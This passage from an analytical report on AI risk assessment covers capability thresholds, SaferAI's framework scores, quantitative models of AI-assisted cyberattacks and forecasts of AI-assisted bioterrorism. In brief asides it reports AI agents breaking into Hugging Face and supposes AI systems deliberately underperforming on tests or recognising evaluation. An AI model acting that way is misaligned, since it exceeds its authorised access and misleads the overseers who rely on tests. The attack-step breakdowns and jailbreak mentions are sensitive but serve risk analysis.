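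The boundary is still a matter of judgement, since an existing weapon with one altered property is partly new. The result also depends on the standard of proof. Suppose two companies have the same test results and both think there is a 30% chance that their model has crossed the threshold. A company that asks whether the model has probably crossed will conclude that it has not, while a company that asks whether it can rule out a crossing will find that it cannot and apply the stricter safeguards. A report of "not crossed" is therefore hard to interpret unless the company explains how sure it had to be.

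A finding that a model has not crossed a capability threshold also does not mean that its risk is low. Suppose five expert teams each make one attempt, and a model raises each team's chance of success from 30% to 50%. That adds one expected success. A different model that gives 200 amateurs a 0.2% chance each, where they had none before, adds 0.4. These numbers are invented, and a later section covers the evidence on real biological uplift. They illustrate how modest help to a few capable groups can add more risk than a more striking change in what novices can do.

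Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. DeepMind calls all of its levels critical, while OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two, so a "critical" level at DeepMind may correspond to High at OpenAI. DeepMind also uses early-warning tests, which are meant to give it time to prepare before a model reaches a level. In September 2025 DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

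### The case for capability levels and the case against

The main advantage of capability levels is that a company can test whether a model has reached one before releasing it. OpenAI could see that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser without forecasting how many criminal groups would want the model or which companies they would attack. Such forecasts of human behaviour are among the weakest inputs to a risk model, and a company eager to release a product can easily choose optimistic ones, whereas a working exploit is much harder to explain away. Companies can also repeat the tests on each new model and start work on safeguards while the model is still some way below the level.

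These advantages depend on good tests, and a test can quickly stop being informative, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows. Comparisons between companies are harder still. OpenAI's leaders proposed in late 2026 that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They wanted to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

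Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk, and capability levels do leave out attackers, targets and safeguards. Astra is rated Critical both when a few vetted testers use it and in the general release, which refuses to write exploits. Its level will also stay the same once the developers of V8 fix the two flaws that Astra found and people install the update, even though those particular attacks will stop working.

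Companies can fairly reply that they consider attackers and safeguards at the next stage, and OpenAI's reports on safeguards do cover both. But that stage has no numerical standard, so companies decide whether the risk is acceptable in the least precise part of the process, after measuring the hazard in the most precise part.

A company could keep the practical benefits of testing and still derive its thresholds from a risk model. Suppose it will accept no more than a 1% chance per year of €1 billion in damage. Using a model of attacks, it estimates that, with present safeguards, the chance exceeds 1% once an AI system can complete 60% of a set of simulated break-ins. It could then set its threshold at 50% to leave a margin. Staff would still only have to run a test before each release, but anyone who disagreed with the threshold could see which assumption to challenge. If the company improved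 its safeguards, it could recalculate the threshold instead of arguing about the meaning of "sufficient".

### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

The research group SaferAI recommends linking tests, safeguards and a stated limit on risk in this way. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

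| Area | Median score | Score for matching the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the highest potential score, perhaps because companies can copy roles such as auditor and risk officer from other industries. They have fewer examples to follow in analyzing frontier AI risk, where the best practices combined score only 39%.

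Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the largest risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. OpenAI's framework quantifies severity but not probability. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies reserved discretion over major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Several measured their risk against competitors' risk, which could let standards fall across the industry.

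The low scores partly reflect the choice of criteria. SaferAI's researchers based them on a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues (2025), and Siméon Campos also co-wrote the assessment. Malcolm Murray, another co-author, has argued elsewhere for quantitative risk models. A company that thinks such models are premature will lose points for it. Stelling and colleagues accept that the scoring involves subjective judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They published a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores so that others could check their work.

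Under the assessment's method, a company also earns credit for having a commitment in its policy, regardless of how good the commitment is or whether staff keep it. OpenAI's governance framework came out after the assessment. It states that the company estimates the probability of harm, which would probably earn credit under the same criteria even though nobody outside OpenAI can see the estimates.

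## Nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattack

SaferAI has also tried to produce the kind of risk estimate it found missing from company policies. In December 2025 its researchers published the general method cited in earlier sections, along with a report applying it to cyberattacks. That report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), presents nine models that use an AI system's benchmark scores to estimate expected annual damage in dollars. In seven of them, AI systems from late 2025 increased the estimated risk. But human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models, and a language model simulating experts did so for the other eight.

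### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe an attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Their categories gave 560 possible combinations. They kept those that had been common in the past and where AI was likely to make a noticeable difference, and removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, which left nine. The levels in the table come from a RAND scale of operational capacity (OC).

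| Attackers | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data-rich organisations | Data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft of login details for resale |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks and other firms | Flooding a service with traffic |
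| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC5: a leading state's top-priority unit | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage |

The team paired the two ransomware models with each other, and did the same with the two sabotage models, to check whether AI helps attackers move on to larger victims.

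The team selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so the nine are not a fair sample of cybercrime. The selection also favours familiar attacks. Experts suggested newer ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues replied that novel scenarios were probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Within those 12 months, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and none of the nine models includes that kind of actor.

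### A baseline for ransomware

Each model multiplies the four factors introduced in the first section: actors, attempts per actor, the probability that all steps succeed, and damage per success. Murray and colleagues based the steps on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network. They included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. This keeps the models small, but when attackers use one tactic several times, an expert has to mentally estimate the combined chance that they succeed every time.

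In the team's worked example, an OC3 group attacks a smaller firm, with 75 to 250 employees. The group copies the firm's data, locks the originals and demands money to unlock them and to keep the copies private. The table shows the team's best guesses for the baseline, without AI.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Run the group's own software | 50% | 30% |
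| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Reach other machines | 65% | 14% |
| Lock the data | 80% | 11% |
| Receive a payment | about 30% | 3.3% |

The table leaves out steps with a baseline of at least 85%, such as collecting the files, because AI could hardly improve them. Including them would lower the final figure slightly.

The 3.3% is much less certain than it looks. In the version of this model that Murray and colleagues published with their method, the chance of running the software plausibly ranges from 20% to 90%, and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 25% to 90%. According to the notes beside both figures, the source material is weak. If both values were at the bottom of their ranges, the result would be one-seventh as large, and if both were at the top, it would be 2.3 times as large.

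Damage is also hard to estimate. In the model, groups seek about $100,000 on average. Groups that used LockBit, a ransomware service, collected $91 million from about 1,700 attacks in the United States between 2020 and 2023, or about $53,000 per attack. Murray and colleagues cite average payouts of about $30,000 in 2024, when police disrupted the service, and about $5,000 in 2025. A baseline from one year can therefore be several times too high or too low the next year, even if AI has no effect.

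To test whether expert review catches bad estimates, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, wrote explanations to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert. They raised the chance of running the software from 50% to 85% and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and cut the chance of collecting the files from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three, but he knew that the model might contain false figures, and he called the two inflated ones only "a little high". The experiment suggests that a forewarned reviewer can notice errors of 20 percentage points or more, but it doesn't establish that the original figures were right.

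### Benchmarks as key risk indicators

To estimate uplift, the team needed key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that experts could use to infer the values in a risk model. Red-teaming and studies of people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date. The team therefore used benchmarks, which anyone can rerun cheaply on a new model.

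Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks that AI models were still far from completing, and chose two from the two dozen cyber benchmarks they considered. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses more than 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles it was given, and the best agent with published BountyBench results had found 12.5% of the flaws.

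The models take as an input the hardest task an AI system can do, so the team had to rank the tasks by difficulty. Because BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, a language model ranked its tasks in four ways, the team merged the rankings, and an expert checked part of the result.

The difficulty ranking is a poor match for what AI systems can do. The best agent had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three ranked as much harder.

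The team also seems to have misapplied this rule to the human experts' answers. The experts had considered only five of the BountyBench tasks, so the team looked for the hardest of the five within the agent's supposed range. It picked a task it described as 13th in difficulty, but its own table ranks that task 16th, which is outside the range. Under the rule, it should have picked the task ranked third. The human estimates for the AI of late 2025 may therefore be too high.

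### Asking the experts

Nobody has data that link a benchmark score to a criminal group's success, so the team used expert elicitation, with questions of this form: if this is the hardest task an AI model can do reliably (more than nine times out of ten), how likely is a group with full access to the model to succeed at this step? The team asked the experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, as well as whether the task itself would help the group.

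The ransomware model required estimates of ten factors: the six steps in the table, the number of groups, attempts per group, the size of the ransom, and the victim's recovery costs. Each expert considered five benchmark tasks per factor, which made 50 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The experts followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). They first worked alone, then discussed their answers in online meetings facilitated by experienced forecasters, and then revised their estimates privately, without having to agree. For every estimate, each expert gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people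 tend to make their ranges too narrow when asked for a fixed interval, such as 90%.

The experts discussed influences that no benchmark measures. Some thought that AI would bring in new groups. Others replied that the main barrier to entry isn't technical, since a ransomware service may demand a deposit and a group needs a reputation that victims take seriously. AI could speed up the search for vulnerable companies, but a group might limit its attacks to avoid attracting police attention. Several estimates for getting into the network stayed flat across the easier tasks and then jumped, in some cases to nearly 100%, once the tasks involved flaws like those that attackers exploit.

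Payment was one of the most disputed steps. Skill at hacking may not make a model better at negotiating, and many companies decide whether to pay according to a fixed policy. The payment step therefore limits how much technical help can raise the risk. If AI made the first five steps certain and changed nothing else, the chance of a paid attack would rise from 3.3% to 30%, a factor of nine. Any further increase in risk would have to come from more groups, more attempts, more victims paying, or more damage per attack.

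The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may be partly because a step that starts at a 70% probability can rise only to 100%, while the number of attacks has no fixed upper limit.

Some experts also seemed to find the exercise difficult. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This test doesn't measure accuracy, since an expert who disagrees with the group may still be right.

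### Simulated experts

Nine models with several capability levels require thousands of estimates. The team used only simulated experts for every model except the one of ransomware against smaller firms. These experts were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 given five written personas, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. Each copy analysed a benchmark task, assessed how the required skills might carry over to an attack, and gave an estimate with a range. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

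Murray and colleagues describe several earlier checks of the simulated experts. The experts could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks from the task descriptions, and their estimates moved in the expected direction when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. Their reasoning resembled that of one of two groups of human experts. When they estimated the same uplift from two different benchmarks, the answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These checks mostly measure the consistency of the estimates rather than their accuracy.

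The ransomware model provides the most useful check because the team had estimates for it from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If their estimates of both the number of groups and the attempts per group were 70% lower, the total number of attempts would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, about 11 times lower, before counting any difference in damage. Murray and colleagues found that the human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk could indeed differ by more than a factor of ten.

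The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were personas of the same language model and so not independent. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI system that could do a harder task, although the prompt specified that it could do all the easier ones too. The team suggests that the error might be in its difficulty ranking rather than in these estimates, or that the human experts' estimates rose steadily only because they saw all the tasks together.

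### Combining the estimates

For each estimate, the team fitted a probability distribution to the expert's best guess and range. It used Beta distributions for probabilities. A Beta distribution stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end, so it suits an expert who thinks that a step has about a 90% chance of success but could be much less likely. For quantities the team used PERT distributions, which have a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, with this average:

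mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert thinks there are most likely 200 groups, but possibly as few as 100 or as many as 900, the mean is (100 + 4 × 200 + 900) / 6 = 300. The long upper range pulls the mean well above the best guess.

A Bayesian network connects the distributions. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In these models, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the steps and the other factors, and from those to the total. Where a step needs several techniques to work, the network uses AND, and where any one of several is enough, it uses OR:

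P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently. A third option, CHOICE, covers cases where attackers can try only one technique, for example because a failed attempt would expose them.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's distributions, multiplies the factors and records the expected annual damage. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert matters because someone who expects AI to help a great deal at one step may expect the same at the others. If the computer mixed answers from different experts, high and low estimates would partly cancel, and the results would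 look more certain than they are.

### Results across the nine models

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI: the state of the art in October 2025, and a system that could do essentially all of the tasks in both benchmarks. At the first level, estimated damage rose in seven models. It rose most for phishing, where the simulated experts expected AI to help with personalised emails and research on victims. The estimates were considerably higher at the second level. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

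In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that an unreliable tool can slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That is possible, but in the prompt published with its method, the team had told them to allow for AI errors and the time people spend fixing them, so they may partly have been repeating the instructions.

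The other cause was statistical, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baseline quantity has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 150, for a mean of 40. A simulated expert raises the most likely value to 25 to account for AI, but gives a range of only 15 to 40. The mean drops to about 26, so the model shows a fall in risk even though the most likely value rose. The same effect could have hidden some of the uplift in the other models. A fairer comparison would use the same estimators for the baseline and the cases with AI.

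The team also divided the credit for each change among the four factors, using logarithms because the factors multiply. If AI doubled the number of groups and quadrupled their chance of success, the first change would get a third of the credit and the second two thirds. No factor dominated across the models, but the number of attempts per actor was never the largest. Among the tactics, running hostile software, causing the final damage and getting into the network gained the most overall. Reaching other machines and gaining greater privileges also had a fairly large influence. The pattern varied so much between models that the one closest to a defender's own situation is a better guide than the average.

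In seven of the nine models, AI at the 2025 level raised the chance that an attack would succeed. The number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft. Evidence from the paired models was mixed on whether attackers would move to larger victims. The number of groups attacking small firms with ransomware rose, but the number attacking large firms barely rose. In the sabotage models, the number of actors attacking large electricity companies rose relative to the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks increased less for the large companies than for the small ones.

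Uncertainty was large and generally grew with the AI's capability. The bars in the team's charts cover only the middle half of the simulated results, so a result outside them would not be surprising. The bars also compare each result with the average baseline, which leaves out uncertainty about the baseline itself. In the ransomware model, a minority of very high values pulled the human experts' average increase above the entire middle half of their distribution. An official who saw only the average would not know how much it depended on those values. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not be enough to resolve it.

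### Steps that depend on each other

Murray and colleagues asked experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, rather than its unconditional chance, reasoning that an attack reaches a step only if all the earlier ones have worked. Multiplying these chances gives the right answer if the expert pictures a group that has already passed every earlier step. An expert who considers only the previous step will underestimate the group's skill. With the mixture of skilled and clumsy groups in the first section, that mistake would produce an 11% chance of completing five steps instead of the correct 16%.

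The models also omit other links between factors. If AI makes ransomware more likely to succeed, more criminals may take it up, but the models do not connect the two. The simulation also draws each value within one expert's answers independently, so it does not capture uncertainty that affects all of them, such as whether AI will be useful to criminals at all.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that the usual assumption that parameters are independent is "rarely justified". It explains that modellers make the assumption anyway because the number of possible correlations grows quickly, from 10 pairs in a model with five parameters to 45 in a model with ten. Murray and two other SaferAI researchers are among the co-authors, so the criticism comes partly from people who built the models.

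An error in the benchmark scores would affect every factor at once. If testers failed to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperformed, all nine models would underestimate its effect. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included in the models, would influence the results more than any other parameter.

### Pathways that nobody modelled

Attackers may also succeed in a way that the modeller did not think of. Bayesian networks usually deal with this through a "leak" term, a probability that the outcome happens even though none of the listed causes produced it. With a leak of λ, the OR formula becomes:

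P = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not included every possible path. The omission matters most when the listed pathway is unlikely to succeed. In the ransomware baseline, a hypothetical leak of 2% would raise the chance of success from 3.3% to 5.2%, an increase of more than half. If the listed pathway had a 50% chance of success, the same leak would raise the total only to 51%.

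The team's use of broad steps partly makes up for this. An expert who estimates the chance of getting into a network can draw on her experience of all the ways in, including ones she could not list. Splitting the step into named techniques would make each part easier to compare with a benchmark but would leave out any technique not on the list. Broad steps don't help with a completely new type of attack, however. An attack that nobody carries out today has a baseline of zero, so its future risk can't be estimated by multiplying the baseline.

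Some omissions push the estimates in the other direction. The models assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's abilities, as if it had no safeguards. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people still get around safeguards, but the models can't show how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk unless somebody adds a term for access. The models also leave out defenders' own use of AI. The team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is a reason to expect some uplift but not to assume that defenders won't use it.

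*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a Bayesian network differently, to decide whether AI has pushed cyber risk past a threshold. In its phishing example, the AI-driven increase in attack volume has four levels and depends on influences such as attackers' tools and the quality of phishing detection. The network therefore includes defences from the start. According to Jackson and colleagues, such networks can't directly represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defence, and they quickly need a great many estimates. A node with four levels that depends on three other four-level nodes needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 64 combinations.

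### Extreme losses

The models are weakest on the rare disasters that matter most for systemic risk. They output a distribution for the *expected* annual damage, whose width reflects how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much damage might vary from year to year.

If every expert agreed on the first section's example, a one in a thousand chance each year of €10 billion in damage, the output would be a single figure of €10 million a year, which a reader could easily mistake for a confident prediction of modest losses. The method paper's sample claim that "we can be 90% confident" that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion is also about an average. It doesn't mean there is a 90% chance of losing more than $1 billion in any given year.

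Asking experts for an average does not solve the problem, because people find it hard to give rare, enormous losses their proper weight. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates the total where such losses are possible, and recommend modelling them separately. Separate modelling would be most useful for the larger sabotage scenario, in which about a million customers lose power. The model includes only economic harm, so the result would exclude any deaths in such a blackout. A regulator also cannot add up the nine totals to get the overall cyber risk from an AI system, because each scenario covers only a narrow type of attack.

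### What a saturated benchmark can still indicate

The "state of the art" in these models dates from October 2025 and was already out of date then, because nobody had updated the public BountyBench results for newer AI systems. The previous section's evidence on GPT-6 Astra came from other tests, so it doesn't translate into a score on either benchmark. But a system that finds unknown flaws in a hardened browser is clearly well beyond one that found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. For the most capable AI of late 2026, the results at saturation are probably the better guide.

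Once AI systems solve every task in a benchmark, their scores show only a lower limit on their ability. If two systems both scored 100%, the models would assign them the same risk, even if one was far more useful to criminals. The benchmark would still be useful for weaker systems, including those that anyone can download and run without a developer's safeguards. If such a system went from 20% to 70% on Cybench, the models could estimate the change in risk, provided the experts' original judgements were sound. To cover stronger systems, the team would have to find harder tasks and consult the experts again.

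Even an unsaturated benchmark score is limited evidence. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought benchmarks were useful for finding out whether a capability exists, but not for judging how likely or harmful its use would be. They worried that AI systems might recognise that they are being tested and that developers might report only favourable results. They wanted tests built around particular risk scenarios, and welcomed more realistic tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. A test in which an AI system has to move through a company's network would be better evidence of whether it could do so in a real attack than a puzzle about encryption would be.

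The baseline is getting harder to measure as well. Murray and colleagues relied on statistics from the previous two or three years, when few attackers made much use of AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as criminals come to use AI routinely. Researchers might then have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI. Murray and colleagues call such studies costly and sometimes impossible, since nobody can realistically test a leading state's spies this way. The studies can also test only existing systems, whereas experts can consider hypothetical ones.

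### What the numbers are for

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They present the results as illustrations, not forecasts, and suggest using them to compare risks and set priorities. They also argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

Dividing the risk with AI by the baseline risk cancels errors that affect both equally, such as a count of ransomware groups that is wrong by half. It doesn't cancel a bias in the simulated experts, which affects only the case with AI. In two of the nine models, such biases may have determined whether the risk appeared to rise or fall. The ranking of scenarios by uplift is therefore not much more reliable than the dollar figures. The list of steps and the experts' arguments are easier to use. For example, a small firm can see that half of the baseline attacks that get into a network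 fail at the next step, and can ask whether its own defences would stop one there.

Outsiders could check at least one of the models' predictions. Murray and colleagues write that one of their OC3 models implies a substantial rise, once AI systems saturate BountyBench, in the number of attacks per ransomware group that both lock data and threaten to publish it. The rise would be large enough for security companies to notice. If it didn't appear, that would be evidence against the model, though not conclusive, since defences might have improved at the same time. Criminals also change tactics for other reasons. Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for combining both threats, now increasingly steals data without locking it, so the number of combined attacks could fall even while AI was making extortion easier.

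## Expert forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Estimates of the risk that someone will deliberately cause an epidemic depend mostly on judgement because, as far as the public record goes, nobody has done it, whereas people who model ransomware can draw on records of thousands of attacks. In a 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. A separate calculation divides a narrower version of the risk into six factors. A laboratory trial, run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026, measured something close to one of them. Using the trial's estimates of uplift in the calculation changes the estimated annual risk from 0.15% to between 0.14% and 0.21%. However, the trial tested novices using AI models from mid-2025.

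### A direct forecast of the outcome

The survey, published as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), involved 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under 13 assumptions about what AI models could do. The table gives some of the results.

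| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% reflects more than uplift. The institute asked participants to suppose that an AI model had passed the test by early 2026. An expert who accepts this premise also concludes that AI is advancing faster than she thought, and may expect much stronger models by 2028. Her forecast then covers the risk from whatever those models can do, including things the test doesn't measure.

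With the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. In the median forecast, these measures together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Some of that reduction may come from stopping people who don't use AI, so the 0.4% isn't strictly comparable with the 0.3%. The 0.4% also assumes new laws, which no AI developer can bring about alone.

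The superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had generally given lower probabilities of catastrophe than biorisk experts. The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%.

### Abilities that arrived early

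Most experts expected the AI abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test existing models. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

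A consistent forecaster would now raise her estimate. Her original figure was an average over two cases, one in which AI passes the test in time and one in which it doesn't:

0.3% = P(pass) × 1.5% + (1 − P(pass)) × risk without a pass

P(pass) could be at most 20%, even if the risk without a pass were zero. Once a model has passed, the case without a pass no longer applies, and the estimate should be 1.5%. Group medians don't have to satisfy this equation, but they suggest that many of the experts would have given a figure well above 0.3% if they had known how good the models already were. Alternatively, a high score on the test may be a weaker sign of danger than the experts assumed.

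### Six factors behind a lone attack

A direct forecast doesn't show which assumption to change when new evidence arrives. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a calculation that does. He considered only deliberate attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, and he counted an outbreak as an epidemic from 10,000 deaths. Murray and colleagues mention his estimates together with a 2025 report by Halstead and Righetti, which concerns AI-enabled computer worms rather than epidemics. His formula is:

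Expected annual deaths = actors × laboratory success × operational success × rate of attempts × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The first five factors have these central values:

| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and technology graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
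| Could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Chance of an epidemic per year** | **0.117%** | **0.031%** | **0.005%** |

Each figure in the last row is the product of the figures above it, and the row sums to 0.15% a year. Righetti's simulation gives the same result, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. The PhDs account for about three-quarters of the total, although graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one.

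The evidence behind the factors is very uneven. Education statistics give a fair idea of how many people have each kind of degree, but Righetti had to estimate the rate of attempts from comparable events. Past plots involving other biological agents suggested about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, and plots to assassinate US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. His figure for graduates is close to the geometric mean of those two rates, much like the Reactor Safety Study's figure for earthquakes.

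He estimated operational success only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory. Laboratory success selects for able and persistent people, so he set the rate for novices above the roughly 20% he estimated for novices in general. He gave this higher rate as 50% in the text but 26% in the tables. Using 50% would raise the total from 0.15% to 0.19%. His summary tables also label this row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.

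For the sixth factor, deaths per epidemic, he chose 2.5 million, using natural epidemics as a guide. Most of the averages he compared were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they dropped to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million once he excluded epidemics with more than 100 million deaths. The expected harm therefore depends heavily on events even rarer than the epidemic itself. Multiplying his central values gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year. His headline figure is 2,000, apparently because he reported the median of his simulations, which is less affected by very large epidemics than the mean is.

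### What a 10-point uplift would imply

Righetti then asked how two hypothetical trial results should change the estimate. In the first, AI enables an extra 10% of science and technology graduates to make influenza virus within three months. In the second, AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. With both results and no added safeguards, he estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimates of that chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The online abstract of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the reviewers' figures as Righetti's own conclusion.

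Only about a third of the increase in Righetti's estimate comes directly from the 10-point rise in the graduates' laboratory success rate. If that rate rose from 1% to 11% and nothing else changed, the total would be about 0.47%. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the PhDs' success rate, make other people far more successful, and double the rate of attempts in both groups without PhDs, since more people may try something that seems likely to work. These guesses are reasonable, but neither trial would test them.

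He valued the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and concluded that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That comparison mixes risk with severity, since any epidemic with 10,000 deaths meets OpenAI's definition, however improbable.

In another of his scenarios, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. This would raise the annual chance of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but it would raise expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000, mostly because epidemics would be more severe. An assessor who tracked only the probability would miss most of the increase in expected deaths.

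### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the laboratory step. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

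Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that modelled the construction of a virus. They received goals but no instructions. The core sequence was cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

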